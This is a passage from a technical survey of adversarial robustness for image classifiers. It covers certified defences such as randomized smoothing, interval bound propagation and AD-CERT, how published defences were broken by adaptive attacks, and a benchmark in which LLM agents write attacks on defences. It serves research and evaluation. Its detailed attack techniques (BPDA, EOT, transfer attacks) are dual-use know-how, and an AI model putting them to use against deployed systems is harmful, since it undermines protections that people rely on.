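If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. If all of them agree, the bound is still only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more noise, which hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 19% at 2.0, while clean accuracy fell from 67% to 57%.

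### Why smoothing falls short of 8/255

If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by ε, the L2 norm of the perturbation is √3,072 × ε, or 55.4ε. A guarantee for an L2 radius of 0.64 therefore also covers L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.64/55.4 = 0.0115, or about 2.9/255.

A budget of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, f would have to give the right label to 99.97% of the noisy copies. With σ = 1, it would need only 96%, but the noise's standard deviation would equal the whole brightness range. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports a certified accuracy of 25% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.75, which is just large enough to cover 8/255.

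The converted guarantee gets weaker as images get larger. On a 256 by 256 pixel image, an L2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an L-infinity radius of less than 0.4/255. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that a different kind of noise would not solve this. Any noise that gives an L-infinity guarantee for every possible f must grow with the square root of the number of pixel values, and they conclude that it eventually obscures the image.

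That conclusion may be too pessimistic for photographs. Cohen and colleagues note that a larger version of the same picture tolerates more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat information. Doubling the width and height doubles the noise needed for the same L-infinity guarantee, but averaging each block of four pixels halves that noise. Higher resolution alone should therefore leave the guarantee roughly unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 the guarantee is still well short of 8/255.

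### Denoising before the vote

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The randomized smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it also applies to a denoiser and classifier combined.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). They found the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, then took the model's estimate of the clean image in a single pass. Removing the noise over many steps produces sharper pictures, but the model tends to add details that were not in the original, which can change what the picture shows.

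| Dataset and L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, certified | With diffusion denoising, certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% |

The method works best at small radii. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, the best earlier method certified 23.4% of images. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is heavy, the diffusion model adds too much detail that was not in the original image.

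The CIFAR-10 classifier in the table was also trained on a larger set of photographs, but the extra data made little difference. A classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned on denoised images, reached 63.8% at a radius of 0.5.

### Interval bound propagation

Smoothing needs only the classifier's predictions, whereas interval bound propagation (IBP) works through the network layer by layer and tracks the lowest and highest value each activation can take.

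Suppose that two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, are 0.5 and 0.4, and the attacker may change each by 0.1. A small layer computes their sum and their difference, then replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. The correct class leads its only rival by

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2.

| Quantity | Original image | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
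| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| m | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The lower bound on m is 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1, so IBP cannot rule out a wrong label. The classifier is in fact robust on this image, because the true minimum of m is 0.1. The IBP bound is lower because it combines the lowest sum, which requires x₁ to be 0.4, with the highest difference, which requires x₁ to be 0.6. If the attacker could change each pixel by only 0.05, the IBP bound would be 0.2, which would prove the classifier robust on this image.

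A slower kind of verifier, branch-and-bound, can prove the result for the full budget by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then m = 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.2, which is at least 0.1. Otherwise the second ReLU gives zero and m is at least 0.5. A real network has thousands of ReLUs, and each can double the number of cases.

### Certified training and AD-CERT

Adversarial training does little to make a network's robustness provable. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tested two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.26% at 2/255 and 41.62% at 8/255, but a branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% and 0.0%, respectively, of the first 500 test images.

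Certified training computes the loss from the bounds. It subtracts the highest possible score of each rival class from the lowest possible score of the correct class, then computes the cross-entropy from these differences. The result is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, while the loss on a PGD image is a lower bound. Training on the IBP loss alone makes networks easy to verify but inaccurate, so recent methods combine it with the PGD loss.

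AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced in June 2026, also uses a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x + δ) + α · IBP loss,

where δ is a PGD perturbation made against the student and KL is the same measure as in TRADES. The weight α is 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

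The teacher gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the first term of the loss is smallest when the student's scores for them differ by log 8, or 2.08. With an ordinary "cat" label, widening the difference would always reduce the term further. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

The table compares AD-CERT with other methods on CIFAR-10. MTL-IBP uses no teacher and adds a PGD loss to the IBP loss. It had the highest certified accuracies among ReLU networks in a 2025 benchmark. In CC-Dist, De Palma's method, the student copies the teacher's internal features.

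| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss alone | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

Under AutoAttack, AD-CERT's accuracy is 68.39% at 2/255 and 36.69% at 8/255, a small lead over CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues also trained both methods in their own setup and report that AD-CERT led by 5.4 points at 2/255, but CC-Dist scored only 59.80% there, almost five points below the result De Palma reported for it. Melis and colleagues accept that more tuning could narrow the gap.

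Combining the losses has raised certified accuracy by nine points over IBP alone at 2/255, and by about half a point at 8/255.

Randomised smoothing is at least as good at the smaller budget. An L2 radius of 0.5 covers every L-infinity change up to 2.3/255, so the 65.5% certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 also holds at 2/255. Their classifier had a clean accuracy of 91.2%, 12 points above AD-CERT's. However, smoothing's certificates have a small chance of being wrong and need 100,000 runs per image.

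### Networks with limited sensitivity

SortNet, introduced in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), leads at 8/255 because its layers limit how fast the class scores can change. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, no class score does either. The gap between the two highest scores can therefore shrink by at most 2ε, so half the gap is a certified radius. If a single run of the network gives a gap of 0.08, that certifies a radius of 0.04, or about 10/255.

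Networks with such a limit are called Lipschitz-bounded. Any ordinary ReLU network also has some limit, but the usual estimate multiplies the limits of all the layers and is far too large to be useful. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) added generated images to SortNet's training data and raised its certified accuracy at 8/255 to 41.78%. That gain of 1.4 points is small compared with the gains from generated images in adversarial training. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this budget.

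### How much of the gap is loose proof?

The most robust adversarially trained network keeps 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and AD-CERT certifies 35.84%. The difference of 39 points has three parts:

| Step | Accuracies compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| From the record network to AD-CERT's teacher, both under AutoAttack | 74.97% and 41.99% | 32.98 points |
| From the teacher to the student, both under AutoAttack | 41.99% and 36.69% | 5.30 points |
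| From the student under AutoAttack to the student's certificates | 36.69% and 35.84% | 0.85 points |

Loose proofs account for at most 0.85 points of the gap. The rest is a real difference in robustness, unless AutoAttack missed many adversarial images for the record network. The difference between accuracy under attack and proved accuracy was also small for a verifiably trained network from 2020, which RobustBench lists with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% proved.

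The proof may be looser at a perturbation radius of 2/255, where the gap between certified accuracy and true robustness is up to 3.3 percentage points for AD-CERT and about 6 points for CC-Dist.

Loose proofs also limit the size of certified networks. The errors in IBP bounds grow with depth, so developers keep these networks small, with seven layers in AD-CERT's case. Most of the 33 points in the table's first row come from larger networks, millions of generated images and longer training. Better proof methods might let certified networks gain some of that improvement too.

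By contrast, the true robust accuracy of De Palma's adversarially trained network at 2/255 could be anywhere between about 1% and 73%. It is probably close to 73%, because AutoAttack has usually been accurate on such networks, but nobody has proved it.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate at 2/255 does not cover changes of 3/255. Budgets in different norms are also easy to confuse. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales Lipschitz-bounded networks to a billion parameters, reports certified accuracy at L2 radii of 36/255 and above. On a CIFAR image, an L2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an L-infinity budget of only 0.65/255, which is well below an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

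Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. If the correct class's score is only very slightly ahead on a certified image, accumulated rounding errors could in principle change the predicted label. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies this problem on fairly small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

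The computation needed to certify a prediction varies widely between methods. A Lipschitz-bounded network produces a certificate with each prediction. AD-CERT's network classifies an image as fast as any other network of its size, but proving the results for the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 took three days on part of an Nvidia A100, and a new image has no certificate until someone runs the verifier on it. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image with smoothing, and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. With diffusion denoising, processing 100,000 copies of one CIFAR-10 image takes about two minutes on an A100. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to reduce this computation, and reports results from a Raspberry Pi 4 using 10,000 copies per image.

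A smoothed classifier can run much faster if it gives only a label, without a certified radius. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied. The classifier will then often abstain, although the certificate still holds.

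## How a claim of robustness is tested

Most defended classifiers have no certificate of robustness, so their reported robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. Evaluators usually start with AutoAttack because it applies the same procedure to every classifier. They then look for signs that the attacks are failing for reasons other than robustness, and finally design an attack specifically for that defence.

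### The standard test and its entry rules

AutoAttack uses fixed settings, and RobustBench accepts only classifiers on which those settings normally work. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence:

| Excluded | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers whose gradients are mostly zero | Gradient attacks have nothing to follow, and the alternatives are either weaker or need fitting to each defence | Thermometer encoding |
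| Classifiers that use random numbers | Gradients become unreliable, and an image's label can change between runs, so robust accuracy needs a different definition | Random resizing |
| Classifiers that run an optimisation for every image | Computing a gradient through the optimisation is very difficult or takes too much computation | Defense-GAN |

Croce and colleagues argue that the defences their rules exclude often hinder gradient attacks without making the classifier much more robust. The rules also exclude some sound work, such as randomised smoothing, which breaks the rule on random numbers although its guarantee is valid. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard, and plan to relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded defences.

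Developers normally have to publish a paper and share the trained model with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack, its only attack that does not use gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks (more than 20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set). An attacker with useful gradients should rarely fail on an image that a random search can get misclassified, so the warning suggests gradient masking. Croce and colleagues added the warning because Square Attack was far more effective than the gradient attacks on the k-Winners-Take-All network described earlier.

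The leaderboard also has a "best known" column, which gives the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has reached, including attacks submitted by outsiders.

### MeanSparse and SODEF

That column matters most for defences that add something to an adversarially trained network. MeanSparse inserts an operation that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. SODEF, from 2021, passes the network's features through a differential equation designed to settle at the same point after a small disturbance. RobustBench lists these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

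| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Base network without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 record network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| SODEF | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

The additions seem to raise robust accuracy by 1.0 to 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but all three networks are 0.6 to 2.4 points less accurate than the networks they started from under the strongest known attacks.

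Both attacks used existing techniques. MeanSparse's operation is flat near the average, which removes part of the gradient. The stronger attack on it was APGD with BPDA, which restores a usable gradient. For SODEF, the attacker ran APGD on the base network, without the differential equation, and tried the resulting images on the full defence. Combined with AutoAttack, these images lowered accuracy by seven points.

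RobustBench marks SODEF's AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable, but neither of the MeanSparse results. The absence of a warning is therefore weak reassurance.

Of the 98 defended models on this leaderboard, only five have a best known accuracy more than 0.2 points below their AutoAttack accuracy. All five change the network's design or combine several classifiers, rather than relying on training alone. This is decent evidence that AutoAttack is accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks. The evidence would be stronger if more people had tried to beat AutoAttack, because the two accuracies also match when nobody has submitted another attack.

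### Signs of a faulty attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini and colleagues, lists checks that can expose a faulty attack. Many test for a hardness inversion, in which a stronger attacker does worse than a weaker one. The invented defence below fails every check.

| Attack | Accuracy | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | 61% | (The developers' headline figure) |
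| PGD, 40 steps, 8/255 | 55% | 20 steps were too few |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 52% | One step should not beat 40 |
| PGD, 40 steps, unlimited budget | 30% | The attacker could replace the whole image, so accuracy should be 0% |
| Square Attack, 8/255 | 47% | A search without gradients should not beat one with them |
| Images made on the undefended network, 8/255 | 41% | A borrowed attack should not beat a direct one |

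The defence's robust accuracy is at most 41%, and probably much lower, since none of these attacks appears to work properly.

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling an attack's number of steps and checking that its success rate stays the same. They note that some attacks needed a million steps.

The test with a very large budget has revealed a flaw in a published evaluation. A 2019 defence based on generative models still classified some MNIST digits correctly when its developers attacked it with an L-infinity budget of 0.5. That budget is large enough to erase any digit, so the attacks must have been failing. Tramèr and colleagues later lowered the MNIST model's accuracy to below 50% by trying a few thousand random perturbations per image. They also found that when they submitted the same unmodified image repeatedly, the model mislabelled it 5% to 10% of the time.

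Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least one gradient-free attack that uses only the predicted label, because a defence that rounds or caps its scores can disable attacks that need them. They also suggest comparing the results with those of PGD image by image. If the gradient-free attack succeeds on images that PGD misses, those images show where to look for the fault. The check is less informative for randomised defences, which hinder gradient-free attacks as well.

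The natural source of transferred images is the same network without the defence, and SODEF failed when tested with images from that source. The evaluator can also run the attack directly on the undefended network, where it should succeed almost every time. If the defence is randomised, the evaluator can fix the random numbers and confirm that the attack succeeds before switching the randomness back on.

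A failed check shows that something is wrong with the attack, but a defence can pass every check and still be useless. Carlini and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that some of the strongest defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy every item on the list. They ask readers not to follow it mindlessly.

### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks look for symptoms of a weak attack. A more direct approach is to give the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the defended classifier so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget, then run the original attack on the altered version:

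1. Take a test image. Make many randomly changed copies well inside the budget, and one or more exactly at its edge.
2. Run all the copies through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the features.
3. Train a new last layer that labels the original and the inner copies 0 and the edge copies 1. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original classifier's.
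5. Attack the original image, and record whether the attack finds any permitted image with the label 1.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

The defence that rounds pixels to the nearest multiple of 20 shows how the test works. Take the earlier image with two grey pixels, 107 and 196, and a budget of 8. Copies within 2 of the original all round to 100 and 200. An edge copy at 115 and 188 rounds to 120 and 180. If u₁ and u₂ are the rounded values, a suitable last layer is

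score = (u₁ − 100) − (u₂ − 200) − 20,

which gives −20 for the inner copies and +20 for the edge copy. Ordinary PGD starting from the original image gets a gradient of zero, never moves, and fails the test. With BPDA and a step size of 4, PGD reaches the edge copy in two steps and passes.

This toy test is too easy, though. Each random draw from the permitted range has about a 4% chance of a positive score, so at least one of 40 draws succeeds about 80% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also run a random attack, with about as many tries as the real attack has steps. The real attack's high success rate means little if the random attack does nearly as well. The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner copies or moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted image, but if the test is too hard, even a good attack fails.

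The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the test. Stronger attacks broke all thirteen defences, either before or during the study.

The worst case was a 2021 defence by Sarkar and colleagues, where the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal averages change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze them and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found the planted example every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

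A defence with a detector needs two tests, because an attack could pass the basic one while ignoring the detector. The regular test plants an image that the detector accepts. The inverted test plants one that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find such an image. An attack that ignores the detector is not expected to do well on both. One detector's original evaluation scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

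The two faulty evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, the attack worked, but the developers aimed it away from the label the classifier predicted instead of from the correct label. When the classifier was already wrong about an image, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted test cannot reveal this mistake, because the altered classifier is always right about the original image. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder.

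The test caught eleven of the thirteen evaluations, but all thirteen were faulty, so this result does not show how often the test would reject a good one. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 0.95, although they broke the defences they targeted. A low score is a reason to look for a better attack, but it does not measure how far the reported accuracy is from the true value.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

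An adaptive attack has to be designed for the finished defence, so developers who change the defence after testing it need a new attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares the attack on the finished defence to the test data in ordinary machine learning, which developers should not use to tune their model.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences came with adaptive tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reported the results for every one. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below the published figures. The developers of twelve defences accepted the results, and the developers of the other did not reply to the first message.

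The usual fault was that developers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without checking whether it suited their own. *The Odds Are Odd*, a detector from 2019, is an example. It adds random noise to a submitted image and measures how much the predicted class's lead over the other classes shrinks. Its developers expected the lead to shrink more for adversarial images, and reported detecting 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

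Suppose the top class for a normal image leads by 4 points, and noise reduces that lead to 3.5. PGD keeps perturbing the image until the wrong class leads by, say, 20 points, and noise might reduce that to 9. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops when the wrong class leads by 0.2, and noise may reverse that lead. Both attacks set off the detector, PGD because noise reduces the lead so much, and the other because the lead is small enough for noise to reverse.

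The developers had also tried PGD with EOT, which makes the wrong label survive the noise but still produces an abnormally large lead. Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective instead. They picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²,

where z are the class scores, so that the attacked image x′ would get the same scores as the ordinary one. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images in one version and 10% in another. When they added EOT to this objective, the detector caught none, fewer than its false alarms on normal images.

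Their attacks were generally simpler than the ones the developers had used. When a defence had many parts, attacking one or two was often enough. One defence included a step that computed log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but produces unstable gradients on a computer. Removing the step was enough to break the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues needed only existing techniques for their attacks, so they conclude that the problem lies in how people evaluate defences. They also conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

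### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in August 2024 shows how an evaluation goes when the defence looks promising. It combines three ideas:

- It shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds noise, enlarges the copies again, adds more noise, and gives the whole stack to one network.
- It attaches a small linear classifier to several of the network's layers, so that each layer gives its own class scores.
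- It combines those scores with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop a few fooled layers from deciding the result.

An invented example with three layers shows what CrossMax does. An attacker has fooled only the third.

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 3.3 | 5 | 0.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Averaging the layers' scores gives "dog". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so layer 3 becomes −8, 0 and −9. It then subtracts each class's highest adjusted score from that class's column and takes the second-highest value in each column. "Cat" now wins, because a very high score from layer 3 can no longer outweigh the other layers' scores. (The published code uses more layers and takes the third-highest value.) But the gradient now depends on which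 layers supply the highest values, and it can jump when their order changes.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to take the defence seriously. It was accurate on clean images, needed one pass through the network and no adversarial training, and its developers reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Its gradients also looked meaningful, because an attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced an image with cat features, which researchers had previously seen in robust networks.

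The results of two existing tests suggested the opposite. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, but it became much smoother when Zhang and colleagues fixed the random numbers. On the planted-example test, the developers' attack succeeded on only 60% of images.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the defence with the official code, which gave slightly lower accuracies than the original paper's best models. They also built two attacks. Each row marked "plus" in the table adds a change to the row above it.

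| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| plus images made with CrossMax replaced by a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| plus gradients averaged over several runs (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| plus more averaging, further tuning of the steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
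| APGD with a plain average and 100 runs averaged | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| plus a larger budget early in the search | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| plus 1,000 steps | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of the PGD and APGD attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax in the attack caused the largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacker computes adversarial images on a version of the network that averages its layers' outputs, then tests them on the real defence. This worked better than attacking the real defence directly, so CrossMax had made adversarial images harder to find without removing them.

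When APGD starts with a larger perturbation budget, it searches within three times the permitted limit for the first 30% of its steps, twice the limit for the next 30%, and the permitted limit for the rest, so the final image stays within that limit.

These figures come from only 100 test images. Zhang and colleagues ran each test ten times and report a spread of 2.4 points around the 10.9%, which reflects the defence's randomness. The choice of images adds a margin of error of about six points. This is too small to support the claimed 61.8%, but it leaves the exact figure uncertain. The developers' larger models, some of them adversarially trained, were not public, so nobody has measured how robust they are.

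The first version of the attack report contained a mistake, so critics of a defence evidently need checking as much as its developers do. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image. After ten stages, a pixel could have moved by 80/255, almost a third of the brightness range. Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the mistake. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program runs them through the original defence. The correction did not change the report's conclusion.

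### Attacks written by AI agents

If AI agents could design adaptive attacks, developers could run many more such attacks before publishing. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how close agents are to being able to do this. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 working implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from an online course. For each defence, the agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy.

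The agent first has to run the defence, then make it differentiable, then attack it with one gradient step, and finally with many. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code in the March 2025 version, completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not contain. Other attempts failed because of the gradients. For a step with no gradient, one agent wrote a substitute that returned the sum of the pixels, which was useless for an attack.

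In the version published at the ICML conference that July, Carlini and colleagues report that an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the research defences. On its own, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the defences, compared with the 75% and 13% already reported for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models had similar scores on the exercises but not on the defences, so exercises are a poor guide to how an agent performs on research code.

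Some of the defences may be sound, so the maximum against which to judge the 37% may be below 100%. The original CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, just over half its clean accuracy of 87.14%, so even AutoAttack would not have broken it under the benchmark's rule.

Opus 4 has long been superseded, but no results for later models appear to have been published. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the project's collection of attack logs, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current agents are much better at the programming that held the earlier ones back, so they would probably break considerably more defences. Measuring how many more would be worthwhile because it would directly test the view of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

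### What a credible report contains

Other people can check a robustness claim only if they can run the defence, and often they can't. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code, but after a few hours' work on each, they had the defences from only 46 running. The researchers who attacked the nine 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

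A credible report therefore needs working code and the trained weights that produced the published figures, with a simple command that classifies one image. It should also include:

- The threat model, and for a randomised defence, how often the attacker may submit an image and what they know about the random numbers.
- Clean accuracy, together with the rate of false alarms if the defence can reject images.
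- An attack designed for the finished defence, an explanation of why it should work, and all its settings.
- Evidence that the attack can succeed, such as a planted-example test or a demonstration on a defence already known to be broken.
- Accuracy at a range of budgets, up to one at which it reaches zero.
- The worst result for each image across all attacks, with the number of images tested.
- The attacked images themselves, so that a separate program can check the size of every change.
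- Earlier defences at their lowest known accuracy. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claimed 99% and later fell to 80%, which later papers should list at 80%.

Readers should demand more of this evidence for some kinds of defence than for others. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a cycle in which adaptive attacks break one proposal after another, with adversarial training and certified methods as the main exceptions. A new variant of adversarial training that scores 60% under AutoAttack probably has a robust accuracy close to 60%. The same score is much weaker evidence for a new layer, a detector or a purifier. Developers who add a defence to an already robust network should at least show that the combination beats the original network under an attack adapted to the addition. The MeanSparse and SODEF papers do not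 show this.

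## Robustness to other perturbations and other attackers

Robust accuracy measured at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 covers only images within that budget. The set of these images is called a ball, although it is shaped like a cube.

A classifier that labels every image in the ball correctly also withstands targeted and black-box attackers who stay inside the ball, as well as blur or camera noise faint enough to keep the image there. A classifier that has only survived gradient attacks may still fail against other attacks, as the k-Winners-Take-All network did against the black-box Square Attack.

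Robustness inside the ball proves nothing about images outside it. Researchers can only measure what happens there.

### What an L-infinity ball leaves out

No single value in an image can change by more than the L1 or L2 norm of the whole perturbation. A classifier that is robust to L-infinity changes of 8/255 is therefore also robust to L1 and L2 changes of 8/255, but changes of that size in L1 or L2 are tiny. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, 0.5, is 16 times as large. The L1 budget of 12 in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) is about 380 times as large.

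An L1 attacker with a budget of 12 can stay well inside the ball by changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by about one step each, or go far outside it by changing 12 values from 0 to 255.

Training against L-infinity attacks can favour classifiers that are weak against such concentrated changes. For a linear classifier with weights w, the largest possible drops in the score are:

- L-infinity: ε × Σ|wᵢ|
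- L2: ε × √(Σwᵢ²)
- L1: ε × max|wᵢ|

Two hypothetical linear classifiers both give the correct class a lead of 0.5 on an image whose colour values can each rise or fall by up to 0.5.

| Attack | Drop with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 | Drop with ten weights of ±1 and the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.58 |
| L1, 12 | 0.12 | 5.00 |

(The last drop would be 12 if the ten values could move further.) The first classifier fails only under the L-infinity attack, and the second fails only under the other two. L-infinity training penalises the sum of the weights, so it would favour the second.

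Maini and colleagues saw something similar in real networks. In an MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks, the first-layer filters typically had a single sharp value. Networks with more such filters tended to be more vulnerable to gradient-free L1 and L2 attacks.

### Training on several norms at once

A classifier can also train against all three norms. The method that Maini and colleagues propose, multi steepest descent (MSD), changes the attack inside the training loop:

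1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Take a separate trial step for each norm. The L-infinity step moves every value by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step moves only the values with the largest gradients.
3. Project each result back into the ball for its own norm.
4. Keep the result with the highest loss, and repeat from there.

They compared MSD with two simpler methods, which run three separate attacks and train either on the worst result or on all three. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands every attack on it.

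| Trained against | Clean | L-infinity, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst of three attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

L-infinity training protected almost as well against L2 attacks as L2 training did, but it left the network weak against L1 attacks. MSD corrected this weakness and lowered L-infinity accuracy by less than three points. The evaluation used 1,000 test images and did not include AutoAttack, so the true accuracies may be somewhat lower.

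A network trained only against L1 attacks still failed against them, with 7.9% accuracy. It resisted PGD reasonably well but not gradient-free attacks, which suggests gradient masking.

Defending against several norms reduced accuracy under L-infinity attacks much more on MNIST. Compared with L-infinity training, MSD lowered that accuracy from 90.3% to 62.7%, but raised accuracy under all attacks from 3.7% to 58.4%.

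### Do L1 attacks need large changes?

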